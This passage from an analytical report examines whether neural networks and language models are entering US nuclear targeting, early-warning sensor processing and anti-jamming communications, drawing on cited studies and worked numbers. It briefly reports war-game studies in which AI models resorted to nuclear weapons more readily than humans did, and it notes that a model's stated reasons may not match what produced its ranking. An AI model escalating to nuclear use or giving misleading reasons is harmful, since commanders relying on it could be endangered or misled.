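Evidence on accuracy is less encouraging. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that civilian harm in Somalia rose after the US military began trying early versions of Maven there. A companion article, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), finds no evidence that the software made targeting more accurate. The rise counts against the claim that AI had already made targeting more precise, but it does not show that the software caused the deaths, since the number and type of strikes can change at the same time.

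The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (2026) reports that software from Rhombus Power, a company that forecasts military events for the government, made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000, or 78%, were correct. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were. A forecaster could be right more often just by predicting each day that no war will start.

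Maven could also reach nuclear planning indirectly. ExecutiveGov reports that the combatant commands, which include STRATCOM, use it. It has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, according to the Pentagon's AI chief in Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. If one of those systems had been supplying locations to the nuclear target database, replacing it would have made the database depend on Maven's neural networks. Whether this has happened isn't public, and it would probably count as use in nuclear command, control and communications only if Maven's own ranking decided the order of a nuclear target list.

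### Language models as planning aids

The functions in the 2022 question seem to be written for networks that each do one narrow job. A single language model can do several, switching between them when a user types a different request. This gives networks more ways to become part of targeting and makes the criteria harder to apply.

A planner could ask a model to read ten thousand intelligence reports and list every place a particular missile brigade has appeared. The model would be identifying targets from text instead of pictures, which probably wouldn't count unless it also ranked what it found.

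Agents, which are language models that operate other software, are a less clear case. An agent might choose the value of each target, run an ordinary solver, compare the results and write up two options for a commander. The solver does the optimisation, but its answer depends on the values, so the network has set the priorities. This should count if planners rely on it. A model that only wrote the code for a new solver should not count, because the finished program contains no neural network. That case may become common, since AI now writes a large share of new software.

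Officers are likely to use neural networks informally first. The Pentagon's AI portal, GenAI.mil, offers models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, and an officer might use one to think through a general planning problem. But such use would not make the model an essential component. Nuclear target data are also much harder to access than ordinary military data. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the planning system of the 1990s kept the most sensitive SIOP information on a separate part of the network. A model would therefore need special approval to work there.

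Unlike a solver, a language model can rank the same targets differently when they are listed in a different order, and the reasons it gives may not be what produced the ranking. A planner can check whether order matters by shuffling the list and running the model again, but it is much harder to detect when the stated reasons are not the real ones.

Chris McGuire, a former State Department expert on nuclear arms control, warns in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* (2026) that in recent studies of war games, AI models resorted to nuclear weapons much more readily than people did. His fellow guest Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the National Security Council, replies that the result depends on what the game is meant to test, since some games are designed to study what follows nuclear use and so require somebody to use a nuclear weapon. Newer models have also replaced those in the studies.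 The results are a reason to test any model that drafts options for commanders, but they are weak evidence of how well a model would rank a list of launchers.

### Should nuclear planners adopt these tools?

Vaddi gives the best argument for using AI in nuclear targeting. In a large nuclear war, strikes on nearby targets would already have destroyed some of the targets on the list, and one warhead's explosion could destroy another incoming warhead. He doubts that people could keep track of all this while a president was making decisions minute by minute. Software that removed destroyed targets from the list could save weapons and perhaps lives.

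Vaddi also thinks that better targeting could reduce the number of weapons the United States needs. Under the assignment formula, two weapons that each have a 0.7 chance of destroying a target have a combined chance of 0.91. If better intelligence raised the chance for a single weapon to 0.91, one would be enough. In Vaddi's example, planners with old information might use two or three nuclear weapons against a mobile launcher in a forest, while a conventional drone already circling nearby might destroy it without any. But that drone would belong to the conventional forces, so a neural network inside it would not make the nuclear planning system more reliant on AI.

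Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that finding a mobile launcher is not enough, because its location has to reach the forces, and the weapon has to arrive, before the launcher moves. Suppose a truck drives at 40 km per hour and a missile takes thirty minutes to arrive. The truck could then be anywhere within 20 km, an area of about 1,260 square km. A weapon that destroys trucks within 3 km covers about 28 square km, or roughly 2% of that area. Roads and forests would limit where the truck could go, but even a neural network that located it perfectly at the moment of launch would not show where it went afterward. Bombers could do better because their crews can receive new information on the way, which may be why SAPE was designed around the B-2.

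Long and Green argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that American intelligence tracked Soviet submarines and mobile missiles more successfully than most analysts believed. If they are right, the United States already had a serious ability to find hidden forces without modern neural networks. That would make AI more useful, because it would have good intelligence to sort, but also less necessary.

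Decoys are a further problem. Geist and Lohn report that in workshops held in 2017 by RAND, a US research organisation, a group made up mostly of nuclear experts concluded that AI could enable states to track and target each other's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included an expert on networks that generate fake examples, disagreed because it thought most machine learning is inherently open to manipulation, which states could exploit to hide their launchers. Image recognition and the tools for making fakes have both improved enormously since 2017. The second group still has the better argument about nuclear targets, because an enemy can spend years preparing its decoys and the attacker has no earlier nuclear war from which to learn which ones worked.

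Even a tool that didn't work could be dangerous. Geist and Lohn observe that a state that believed a rival could track its nuclear forces might fear for them and be tempted to fire first in a crisis. The New Republic quotes a similar warning from John Shanahan, the retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre. This risk is a good reason for governments to hold back, but it may not persuade planners. As Vaddi notes, American strategy includes threatening an enemy's nuclear forces, so the United States would not want to give up an advantage in finding them.

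Horowitz expects armed forces to be careful, because they find systems that contain AI hard to validate and they want nuclear systems above all to work. He also argues that the more confident a state is that its forces could survive an attack and strike back, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI. The United States has missile submarines that are very hard to find, so on this reasoning it is under little pressure to take such risks. But this second argument is about dangerous uses, such as automating the response to a warning. A ranked list that officers review looks much less risky to the people who would approve it, so it is easier to adopt. According to Vaddi, recent US defence legislation encourages machine learning in decision support and requires human action to carry out decisions on nuclear use. Ranking software with a human reviewer would be consistent with both.

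The New Republic found job listings from General Dynamics and Lockheed Martin for AI engineers to work at STRATCOM, and one from DEFCON AI for an expert to help model nuclear planning. The DEFCON AI job involves modelling and simulation, so the resulting software might fall under the exclusion for wargaming. The other listings concern simplifying command and control and supporting the deterrence mission, which could include ranking targets but could just as easily mean summarising documents.

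China probably has less need for such software. Outside analysts have generally understood its nuclear plans as retaliation against a limited set of fixed targets, such as cities and bases, which planners can rank by hand long in advance. A larger Chinese arsenal aimed at American missiles and bombers would make selecting and ranking targets harder and give Chinese planners the same reasons to automate it that American planners have had since the 1980s.

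## Cleaning sensor data for early warning

The forecasters thought a neural network was most plausible in two functions, trajectory planning and de-noising. In early warning, de-noising means separating a missile from wildfires, sunlight on clouds and the sensor's own random flicker.

Rule-based software has cleaned sensor data for early warning since the Cold War. Hays (2026) writes in *On the Precipice*, a study of American NC3 modernisation, that the first big warning radars used automatic processing to pick possible missiles out of cluttered echoes. The warning satellites that followed in the 1970s automatically recognised the heat of a missile's exhaust. A neural network would therefore replace an existing program or work beside one, which is a smaller change than taking over a person's job.

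### From sensor to command centre

An infrared satellite repeatedly measures the brightness of each patch of ground in its view. Software subtracts the expected background from each picture and flags the patches that are still too bright. It then links flagged patches in successive pictures into a track, which helps distinguish missiles from fires, since fires mostly stay in place. The track gives a rough launch point and direction. After a few minutes the missile's engines burn out, and the satellite loses most of the heat it was following.

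Radars pick up the missile once it rises above their horizon. The delay of each echo gives the missile's distance. Echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance, so an object twice as far away returns a sixteenth as much. Radar software adds up the echoes of many pulses to make faint objects visible, then links the detections into its own track. By this time the missile is coasting, so the software can calculate where it will land.

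According to Saltini and colleagues, both tracks go into the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system, whose algorithms combine the feeds and characterise the threat. Other software calculates the time to impact and compares the tracks with intelligence to help judge whether the alarm is genuine. Staff then convene senior leaders in a series of conferences, first to assess the warning and then, if the signs of a launch grow stronger, to confirm details and consider a response.

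For the first several minutes of an attack, leaders may have no radar track, only infrared data. Hays thinks an indication from the current infrared satellites, the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), might be enough on its own to wake the President. The software that cleans the infrared data is therefore more important than its low-level role suggests.

### A filter and a network

The usual model of the problem is

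x = s + n

where x is what the sensor records, s is the true signal and n is the noise. The software sees only x and has to estimate s.

A simple classical filter averages several pictures. Suppose the noise in one patch typically varies by 10 units and a missile adds 20. In a single picture, bell-shaped noise alone exceeds 20 about once in 44 times, which is far too often. Averaging 16 pictures divides the noise by the square root of 16, leaving 2.5, while a steady signal stays at 20 and stands out. But if the missile crosses the patch during only two of the 16 pictures, it adds only 20 × 2/16 = 2.5 to the average, no more than the typical noise. A classical filter can therefore also erase a missile, but its advantage is that an engineer can calculate this by hand, then use a shorter average or one that follows a moving object.

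To train a neural network for the same job, engineers collect many pairs of noisy recordings and true signals. They adjust the weights to make the average squared error as small as possible:

(1/N) Σ (f(xᵢ) − sᵢ)²

Here f(xᵢ) is the network's output for recording i, and N is the number of pairs. This error is smallest when the network outputs the average of all the true signals that could have produced the recording, weighted by how often each occurred in the training data.

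That average can erase a real missile from the output. Suppose the sensor records a faint smudge. In the training data, 999 out of 1,000 such smudges were noise, with a true signal of 0, and one was a missile with a signal of 20. The output that scores best in training is then 20/1,000 = 0.02, and the operator sees an empty patch of sky. If the engineers add missiles to the training data until half of such smudges are missiles, the best output becomes 10. With an alarm threshold of 8, every such smudge then raises an alarm, including the harmless ones.

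Engineers can change the formula, for example by penalising missed missiles more heavily, or they can have the network output a probability. Either way, somebody still has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one missile. A classical threshold requires the same decision but records it as one number that a reviewer can see and question, whereas in the network it is partly hidden in the mix of training examples.

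A network can also add a false missile plume to the data. If nearly every streak of a certain shape in the training data came from a rocket, and sunlight reflecting off clouds forms half of that shape, the network may fill in the rest and show a complete plume. A simple filter would probably have left the streak ragged, and an experienced operator might have doubted it. Operators therefore need to be able to see the original recording as well as the cleaned one.

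Published accuracy figures can mislead. Researchers who train networks to find small targets in infrared pictures often report false alarms per million pixels. At one per million, a sensor that takes a million-pixel picture every second would produce 86,400 false detections a day. Linking detections into tracks removes most of them, because random flashes seldom line up into a plausible flight path. It helps much less with a reflection that lasts for minutes and moves with the sun. A warning system's performance depends on how well it rejects these persistent false detections, which scores on single pictures barely measure.

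### Training for an attack that nobody has recorded

No country has recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so there is no real example to train on. Warning satellites have recorded plenty of test flights, space launches and missiles fired in conventional wars, but these only show what one launch looks like, not hundreds at once with decoys and jamming, and with nuclear explosions disturbing the radars.

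Engineers can partly solve this problem by using the formula x = s + n. Satellites record harmless background all the time, so engineers can add a simulated missile to a real recording. They then know the true signal exactly and can make as many examples as they like. The method fails when the missile and the background affect each other, as when thin cloud dims the exhaust or a bright source overloads the sensor. It also depends on an accurate simulation of the missile, and engineers know least about a rival's newest missiles.

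The same difficulty arises in the neighbouring field of recognising targets from several kinds of sensor. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Fusion-based Target Recognition Systems* explains that enough real data are hard to obtain across a wide range of conditions, so the laboratory supplements them with synthetic data and measurements of scale models. Its networks are for recognising ordinary military targets, and there are presumably far more real examples of those than of nuclear attacks.

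Gaps in the training data are dangerous because they can make a network miss many missiles at once. If a filter misses each missile with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, it will practically never miss all ten missiles in a small attack. But a network that fails to recognise a new type of missile may miss all ten. Testers cannot easily rule this out when they have no example of the new type.

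### What the two-sensor rule buys

According to Hays, the Pentagon issued its guidance on using two independent kinds of sensor in response to false alarms in 1979 and 1980. He adds that the term "dual phenomenology" does not appear in unclassified government documents, so the public doesn't know exactly how the rule works or when leaders may act without it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the rule can reduce false alarms. Suppose infrared satellites see a million harmless events a year, such as fires and reflections, and mistake 1 in 100,000 of them for a missile. That gives 10 false alarms a year. If an independent radar wrongly confirms 1 in 1,000 of those, there are 0.01 confirmed false alarms a year, or one per century on average.

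Even that may not be low enough to justify acting on alarms automatically. If the chance of a real attack in any year were 1 in 1,000, a confirmed alarm would be ten times as likely to be false as true. Commanders therefore also have to judge whether an attack makes sense in the circumstances, which sensors can't detect.

The calculation depends entirely on independence. Let c be the share of the satellites' false alarms whose cause also fools the radar channel. The number of confirmed false alarms per year is then

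10 × [c + (1 − c) × 0.001]

If none of the false alarms have a shared cause (c = 0), 0.01 a year get through. If 1% do, the rate rises to 0.11 a year, or about one every nine years. At 10% it is one a year, and at 100% the second sensor adds nothing and all ten get through.

A single neural network serving both channels could create such a shared cause in several ways. Engineers might train it on infrared and radar data from the same simulator, so that any mistake in the simulator affects how it interprets both. They might also build a fusion network that combines both feeds into one score for the likelihood of an attack. A very strong infrared signal could then push the score over the threshold even though the radar had detected almost nothing, and the display would report a confident detection based on two sensors, although the signal came almost entirely from one.

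Cueing, in which one sensor directs another to a particular area, is useful because a radar that concentrates on a small area can find fainter objects. But suppose the software also lowers the radar's threshold in that area, and the chance of a false confirmation rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50. There would then be one confirmed false alarm every five years on average, even though both sensors were working normally.

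Hays expects future AI to combine sensors in much this way, dividing tracking among American and allied radars and improving cueing between them. He thinks this could reduce false alarms, and that clearer data could give leaders more time to confer. He also warns that automation built for speed might bypass the sensors that should corroborate the first indication. The same system could have both these benefits and this flaw. The safest design would probably use separate networks, trained by separate teams on separate data, and combine their results with a simple written rule.

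In some directions there may be no second sensor to protect. The United States closed its southward-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia, which, Hays writes, left the country more exposed to missiles from the south. Guillot (2026), the commander of NORAD, told the Senate in *Statement of General Gregory M. Guillot, United States Air Force* that Russia's Sarmat missile is meant to be able to approach from the south and evade the older radars. For such a missile, planners would have more reason to use a neural network to extract more information from the infrared data, but less other data to check the result against.

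### Three false alarms

In November 1979 a training tape simulating a Soviet attack ended up running on NORAD's live warning computers. Officers held a conference to assess the threat but did not go on to discuss a response. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused more false warnings. Hays writes that both errors put American nuclear forces on higher alert.

In the third case, in September 1983, a new Soviet satellite warning system reported five American missiles in flight because its sensors had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because he didn't believe the United States would start a nuclear war with so few missiles.

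Only the 1983 alarm resulted from a failure to filter out noise. A better filter, or a network trained on similar reflections, might have prevented it. But if the engineers had known to include such reflections in the training data, they could also have written a rule about them.

The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from faults in equipment that the combined sensor data passed through. The satellites and radars themselves were not reporting an attack, so cleaner sensor data would not have helped. Staff could discover the mistake because they could check with the sensors directly. A fusion network would sit at a similar point in the chain, so each sensor site would still need its own line to the command centre that the network cannot alter.

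### Pathfinder

The best-known use of machine learning at NORAD is Pathfinder, a program that combines data from radars and other sources into one picture of the airspace over North America. Air Force Times' *NORAD is using artificial intelligence to see the threats it used to miss* (2021) reports that it can combine data from more than 300 sensors. NORAD tested it on records from 2015, when a man landed a gyrocopter, a small rotor aircraft, on the lawn of the US Capitol. No single system had detected the gyrocopter, but Pathfinder found it easily in the combined data.

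Much of the gain comes from data that older software threw away. A radar normally discards weak or confusing echoes as clutter to avoid overwhelming the operator. Defense Daily's *NORAD/NORTHCOM Pathfinder Algorithms Used in Middle East for Target Identification* explains that Pathfinder searches those echoes for aircraft. In 2021 General Glen VanHerck, then NORAD's commander, said that operators had not been analysing about 98% of the data from one set of its radars, according to Defense Daily. Most of what a radar discards really is weather, birds and ground, so that figure overstates the loss.

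The prototype took in live radar data, the position signals that aircraft broadcast, flight plans and weather reports. An executive at Kinetica, which supplied the data software, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a single feed could produce 400 to 500 million records a day, or roughly 5,000 a second. He said that for NORAD "weather and clouds are noise", which machine-learning algorithms could filter out. The program also matches detections of the same object from different sensors. The filtering is clearly de-noising in the sense of the 2022 question, and the matching is the kind of fusion described above.

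How much it helps is less clear. In 2020 the officer in charge said he had no measurements showing whether it sped up the work. A few months later the head of the Pentagon unit that helped develop it told reporters that it had cut minutes from the roughly 12 that operators have to decide about an attack through North American airspace. Neither the gyrocopter test nor the claim about minutes includes a false-alarm rate, which is the most important number for a tool that searches through clutter.

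These accounts describe Pathfinder's method only as "machine learning", so Pathfinder has no documented neural network. Methods without a neural network would suit records of aircraft positions well.

Whether Pathfinder belongs to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is also disputed. Mishra and Reiner list it as a use of AI in NC3 and connect it with detecting incoming nuclear weapons. In the same month, the retired general John Shanahan wrote for the Arms Control Association that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3. Both can be right only if Pathfinder lies outside NC3 or counts as indirect integration. Shanahan considers indirect integration all but certain, and worries that leaders may not know when AI in a neighbouring system has shaped what they see.

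Pathfinder could count as part of nuclear command, control and communications because bombers and cruise missiles can carry nuclear weapons, and NORAD gives the US and Canadian governments their integrated warning and attack assessment. Janes' *US Air Force contracts Kinetica for NORAD/NORTHCOM Pathfinder data fusion effort* cites an Air Force spokesperson who said Pathfinder's results go to senior decision makers as well as operators. But the published descriptions concern air defence, and the prototype's inputs would be useless for tracking a ballistic missile in space, although Kinetica planned to add space surveillance and classified data later.

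Pathfinder seems to be adjacent to the nuclear warning system rather than part of it, and the evidence does not support counting it towards a yes. NORAD was already using it in early 2021, well before IST and Metaculus asked their question, and forecasters who gave the United States a 20% chance evidently did not think it had settled the matter. NORAD has said little recently to change that. Guillot described the reuse of Pathfinder's algorithms against drones when he was deputy commander of American forces in the Middle East, but his 2026 statement to the Senate as NORAD's commander mentions neither Pathfinder nor AI. Budget statements leave out many things, so the omission is weak evidence either way.

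### New software for missile warning

A neural network for ballistic missile warning is more likely to be used in FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution), the new ground software that will process data from the current infrared satellites and their successors. Space Systems Command, the part of the Space Force that buys its equipment, awarded SciTec a $259 million contract for FORGE in April 2025 (Space Systems Command, 2025).

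Government auditors warned in 2023 that key parts of FORGE might not be ready until after 2025, and the Space Force arranged an interim ground system for the first new satellites, as DefenseScoop (2025) reported. Breaking Defense's *Space Force FORGEing ahead with missile warning ground system* (2025) says the service split the programme into smaller pieces, and gives 2028 as the predicted date for a fully working command-and-control component.

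The data processing is further along. Space Operations Command (2025) announced that the 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado had accepted it for operations on 23 September 2025, and that it had improved speed, accuracy and resistance to cyberattack. According to SpaceWar, an earlier trial had run FORGE's framework on real events alongside the legacy systems. Engineers could safely test a neural network in this kind of setup. But the announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rates, and none of this is evidence that FORGE contains a neural network.

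FORGE's early use has been for events in regional conflicts. Space Systems Command expects it to begin supporting the 2nd Space Warning Squadron, which keeps the national missile watch around the clock, by early 2027. If that date holds, the Space Force will have less than a year to add a neural network to the national system before the 2028 deadline. It will probably want to spend that time making sure the new software works, since this is its most sensitive warning software.

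The need for neural networks is also limited. Satellites have detected launches of large intercontinental missiles without them for more than fifty years, because these missiles burn very brightly. Networks could help more with small battlefield missiles and gliding weapons, which give off less heat. An operator could reasonably introduce them for regional warning first, and that system might not be part of any nuclear function.

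Certification also slows adoption. Hays explains that the current infrared satellites have passed a nuclear certification meant to show that they will perform as intended even under attack. The Pentagon is also launching many smaller tracking satellites that lack this certification, and he asks how much weight their lower-quality data should carry in a nuclear decision. Engineers will find it easier to use neural networks on these smaller satellites, but those networks would not be an essential component of nuclear warning as long as commanders treat the satellites' data as a supplement.

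Missile defence could bring a neural network into early warning sooner. An interceptor has to pick a warhead out of a cloud of debris and decoys within minutes, which is too fast for people and hard to do with written rules. The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with AI for this, according to Hays. The upgraded warning radars are used for both missile defence and warning, so if a contractor installed a network to clean their data for interceptors, the same cleaned tracks could flow into NORAD's attack assessment. Whether that met the 2022 criteria would depend on whether the assessment used the network's tracks or kept a separate feed from the old filter, which the military is unlikely to publish.

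## Keeping messages readable through noise and jamming

An enemy can try to stop a nuclear order from arriving by jamming the radio links that carry it. Modulation and anti-jamming, the last two functions in the 2022 question, concern these links. The forecasters picked neither as a likely place for a neural network, and the way the links work gives some support to that view.

### Four kinds of link

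The United States has an everyday communications network for nuclear command and a smaller set of links, called the "thin line", that should keep working through a nuclear war. Guerrero (2019), in *Resilient Communications for Command and Control of Nuclear Forces*, describes four kinds of link in the thin line:

- Landlines. They resemble a commercial telephone network, and an attack on their fixed sites could cut them.
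- Ultra-high-frequency radio, mainly to and from aircraft. It works only along a line of sight and can black out during a nuclear attack, though it recovers afterwards.
- Extremely-high-frequency satellite links. Their narrow beams are hard to detect or jam, and a nuclear explosion should interrupt them for only a few minutes.
- Very-low-frequency (VLF) and low-frequency radio. These signals travel hundreds or thousands of miles, and nuclear tests did not disrupt them, but they carry little data. The Navy's E-6B aircraft can send them through long wires that trail behind the plane.

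Guerrero writes that China also has satellites that serve both nuclear and conventional forces, and VLF transmitters at Changde and Datong for its submarines.

Having several links helps because they fail for different reasons. If each of four links independently had a 10% chance of failing, all four would fail once in 10,000 attempts. As with the two-sensor rule, the benefit shrinks if one cause can disable several links at once.

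Orders can also be very short. *Command, Control, and Communications (C3)*, a chapter from a 1981 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, gives the example of a 20-bit message. Twenty bits allow just over a million messages, enough to select one of many prepared plans. At 75 bits per second, the rate Guerrero gives for satellite links under stress, sending such a message takes about a quarter of a second. Real orders are probably longer because they must include proof that they are genuine, but they can still be short enough to repeat many times.

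A strike that is not among the prepared plans needs a much longer message. Adaptive planning therefore needs faster links, and faster links are easier to jam.

### How a fixed design resists jamming

Encryption hides the content of a message but does not stop jamming, because a jammer only has to drown out the signal. The usual defence is spread spectrum, which spreads the signal over a much wider band of frequencies than the data need. In frequency hopping, one form of spread spectrum, the transmitter and receiver jump between channels many times a second, following a shared secret sequence. The jammer must either guess the next channel or spread its power thinly over all of them.

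Another method multiplies each bit by a fast secret code. The receiver multiplies what it receives by the same code, which returns the wanted signal to a narrow band and spreads the jammer's signal over a wide one.

Engineers measure the protection by the processing gain:

G = W / R

where W is the bandwidth of the spread signal and R is the data rate. They usually express it in decibels (dB), which are 10 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. An illustrative link that spreads 75 bits per second over 1 GHz has a gain of 13.3 million, or about 71 dB. The U.S. Air Force Academy's *EP for Communications* puts the typical range at 10 to 60 dB.

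Equipment losses and the signal strength that the receiver needs use up some of this gain. *EW 102*, a textbook on electronic warfare, calls the rest the jamming margin. The table assumes 3 dB of losses and a required signal 10 dB above the noise. The two slowest rates are Guerrero's for strategic satellite links. The fastest is the top speed of the current protected satellites, according to Microwaves & RF's *Inside the Advanced Extremely High Frequency Satellite Network*.

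| Data rate | Processing gain over 1 GHz | Jamming margin | How much stronger than the signal the jammer can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 bits per second | 71 dB | 58 dB | about 670,000 times |
| 19,200 bits per second | 47 dB | 34 dB | about 2,600 times |
| 8.192 million bits per second | 21 dB | 8 dB | about 6 times |

Sending slowly buys most of the protection, and it needs no learning.

VLF channels are too narrow for this. A 200 Hz channel carrying 50 bits per second would have a gain of only 4, or 6 dB. VLF links rely more on powerful transmitters, and a distant jammer would need a very large antenna. The links work very well in peacetime. Guerrero cites an American admiral's claim that communication with Trident missile submarines had been available more than 99.99% of the time, and that no submarine on alert had ever missed an exercise launch order.

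### Reading a faint signal

A neural network could replace part of a radio receiver, most usefully on VLF, where the signal reaching a submarine is faint and lightning around the world adds sharp bursts of noise. A standard receiver adds up many samples of the signal and uses the total to decide whether the sender meant 1 or 0. If 100 samples should each contribute +1 but lightning turns one into −150, the total is −51 and the receiver gets the bit wrong.

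A simple remedy is to limit every sample to between −3 and +3, which brings the total back to 96. But a limit that is too tight removes part of the signal, and the best limit changes with the noise. Better classical methods have to estimate the properties of the noise first.

A team from the Chinese Academy of Sciences tried to avoid that estimate in *A Novel Demodulation Scheme of MSK Signals* (2023). MSK, or minimum-shift keying, is a modulation common on VLF that sends bits as small shifts in frequency. The team kept most of the standard receiver and used two small neural networks only for the step that adds up the samples and decides which bits were sent. In simulated lightning-type noise, this made fewer errors than a classical method that performs close to the theoretical best. It also beat networks that replaced the whole receiver, which trained poorly on such noise.

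The improvement over the classical method was probably small, since that method was close to the best possible. Part of the improvement may come from a change to how the transmitter encodes the bits, which needs no neural network. The simulation assumed perfect receiver timing, and each test used only 10,000 symbols, too few to measure error rates much below one in 10,000. The simulated carrier frequency was 200 Hz, while the VLF band starts at 3,000 Hz.

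Other studies show similar limits. *DeepReceiver* (Zheng, Chen and Yang, 2020) replaced an entire receiver with one network and got fewer errors in simulation than a baseline that made a firm decision at each step. Engineers can usually gain about 2 dB over such a baseline without a network, by also passing on how certain each decision is. For shortwave radio at sea, *海面短波地波通信中基于DNN神经网络的单样本极化滤波器预测研究* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2020) found that a network needed about 5 dB less signal than a classical filter to reach an error rate of one in 10,000. The advantage appeared only when the signal was more than about 15 dB above the noise. With weaker signals, where a submarine would most need help, the two did about equally well.

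Even a 5 dB gain would let a submarine receive only about one metre deeper, because seawater weakens a 20 kHz signal by roughly 5 dB per metre. The navy could get nearly the same gain by sending the message three times and combining the copies. For a 20-bit message at 75 bits per second, that takes an extra half second.

A learned VLF receiver seems the easiest use of a neural network on these links for a navy to accept. Navies transmit to submarines in peacetime, so engineers can record many real signals with known content, which early-warning engineers cannot do for a nuclear attack. The receiver can also run the old method alongside the network. Because the crew authenticates an order after receiving it, a mistake by the network is much more likely to lose a real order than to create a false one. If crews depended on such a receiver, it should count under the 2022 criteria, because recovering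 bits from lightning noise is de-noising, even if a strict judge would not call it modulation.

### Recognising the interference

A neural network could also identify what is disrupting a link. The radio would give it a picture of signal strength by frequency and time, and the network would label the interference as, for example, a steady tone, a jammer sweeping across the band or lightning. The response would then follow written rules, which engineers could still inspect.

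More research has been published on the related task of recognising how a signal is modulated. *Research Progress of Deep Learning Enabled Automatic Modulation Classification Technology*, a Chinese survey, explains that traditional methods do worse when the signal is weak compared with the noise, which is one reason to use neural networks.

Even after a receiver identifies a jammer's tone, filtering it out also removes the part of the signal at that frequency. *Deep Learning-Based Anti-Narrowband Interference MSK Noncoherent Receiver*, another Chinese study, proposes a learned receiver that accounts for this distortion.

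### Choosing how to transmit

The most ambitious use is to let a network choose the frequency, power or modulation while a jammer is active. Most research on this uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a network for choices that work. *Multi-Mode Anti-Jamming for UAV Communications*, a Chinese study of drones, shows how engineers set up the problem:

- The state is what the radio knows when it chooses. Here it is the last 100 milliseconds of measurements of the radio spectrum.
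- The action is a channel and one of three modes. The drone can hop to another channel, send its message by reflecting the jammer's own signal, or collect energy from the jamming to recharge.
- The reward has one score for communication and another for energy. A successful hop earns +2 for communication and −1 for energy, a successful reflected message earns +1 for each, and successfully collecting energy earns −1 and +2. A failed attempt to communicate or to collect energy costs points.

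The network learns to estimate Q(s, a), the long-term value of taking action a in state s. For each score, training moves this estimate toward

r + 0.9 × max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the last term is the value of the best action available there. The 0.9 makes later rewards count a little less.

The radio then combines the two scores and picks the action with the highest total. If communication and energy matter equally, a successful reflected message earns an average of 1 point and a successful hop only 0.5, so reflection has the higher immediate reward. If only communication matters, the hop earns 2 and reflection 1. A nuclear link would need the second setting, because a radio with the drone's balance would sometimes sacrifice communication to save power.

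In simulation, the method learned 64% faster than conventional deep reinforcement learning and kept the chance of an interrupted link below 20% as the jamming changed. The 64% figure does not show whether either method is better than ordinary frequency hopping with a secret sequence. An interruption rate near 20% would be far too high for a single nuclear link, although the Trident figure of 99.99% is not a fair comparison because nobody was trying to jam those submarines in peacetime.

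The simulation leaves out real radio hardware, and the study lists hardware tests as future work. According to the study, reinforcement learning also struggles against completely random jamming, which has no pattern to learn. A nuclear war would also disturb the atmosphere and expose radio links to jammers that the enemy had kept hidden until then.

In the 2026 paper *Multi-User Collaborative Jamming Deception for UAV Communications*, a team led by Beihang University in Beijing (Zhang, Yang and colleagues) had each ground user send its real message on one band and a decoy signal on another. The jammer in their model puts more power wherever it detects a stronger signal, so it wastes some on the decoy. In simulation, the learned method came close to the best result their theory allowed. The model assumes the jammer measures only power and cannot tell the decoy from the message, but a capable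 military opponent might be able to.

### Why this suits nuclear links badly

When a transmitter changes its frequency or modulation, the receiver has to change to match. Guerrero notes that developers of adaptive radios had not worked out how to coordinate these changes when the two ends experience different interference, or how radios can find each other without revealing themselves. Agreeing on a secret sequence in advance avoids both problems.

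Reinforcement learning also requires feedback on whether each choice worked. A submarine listening on VLF does not reply, so there is no confirmation that the message arrived and no reward for the network to learn from. The method cannot be used on this link, where a better signal would be most useful, unless engineers train the network beforehand on simulated receivers.

The enemy can learn too. Suppose a link has 100 channels and the enemy can block 10 at a time. Hopping at random loses about 10% of transmissions whichever channels the enemy blocks, and error-correcting codes can repair that. A learned policy that stays on the 20 quietest channels loses nothing if the enemy never adapts, but it loses half its transmissions if the enemy works out the policy and blocks 10 of those 20. The enemy could also jam the good channels lightly for months so that the network learns to avoid them.

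According to the Chinese drone study, machine learning may be able to break fixed hopping. This is a serious concern for simple or repeating sequences, but a much weaker objection to sequences that military equipment generates from a secret key.

Learned receivers have their own vulnerability to adversarial attacks, in which an attacker adds a signal designed to make the network misread the message. *AIR* (2023) examines such attacks on DeepReceiver. Attacking a submarine this way would be harder than attacking a nearby drone, because the attacker would need a powerful VLF transmitter.

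MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Testing Infrastructure for Evolved Strategic SATCOM System* says that the next American nuclear communications satellites will arrive "by the 2030s" with advanced waveforms and anti-jamming technology. It does not mention neural networks.

### Routing orders and defending computers

At a 2025 conference covered in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), Major General Ty Neuman of US Air Force Global Strike Command said that AI should work out the fastest and most secure path for a message from the President to the forces. He argued that a human operator could not tell which of many paths an enemy had compromised.

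It is unclear whether choosing a message's path would count. Software that moved an order off a jammed satellite link would do much the same job as an anti-jamming system, though choosing a path is not modulation or, strictly, anti-jamming. The military also probably doesn't need such software for short orders, because it can send them by every route at once. Choosing a path matters more for long messages, such as new target data, and when officers fear that an enemy is reading or altering traffic on one of the routes.

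At the same event, Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force briefly mentioned cybersecurity as an area where AI could find trends useful to decision-makers. A neural network for this purpose would learn a computer system's normal traffic and flag departures from it, such as a maintenance account that suddenly copies files at night.

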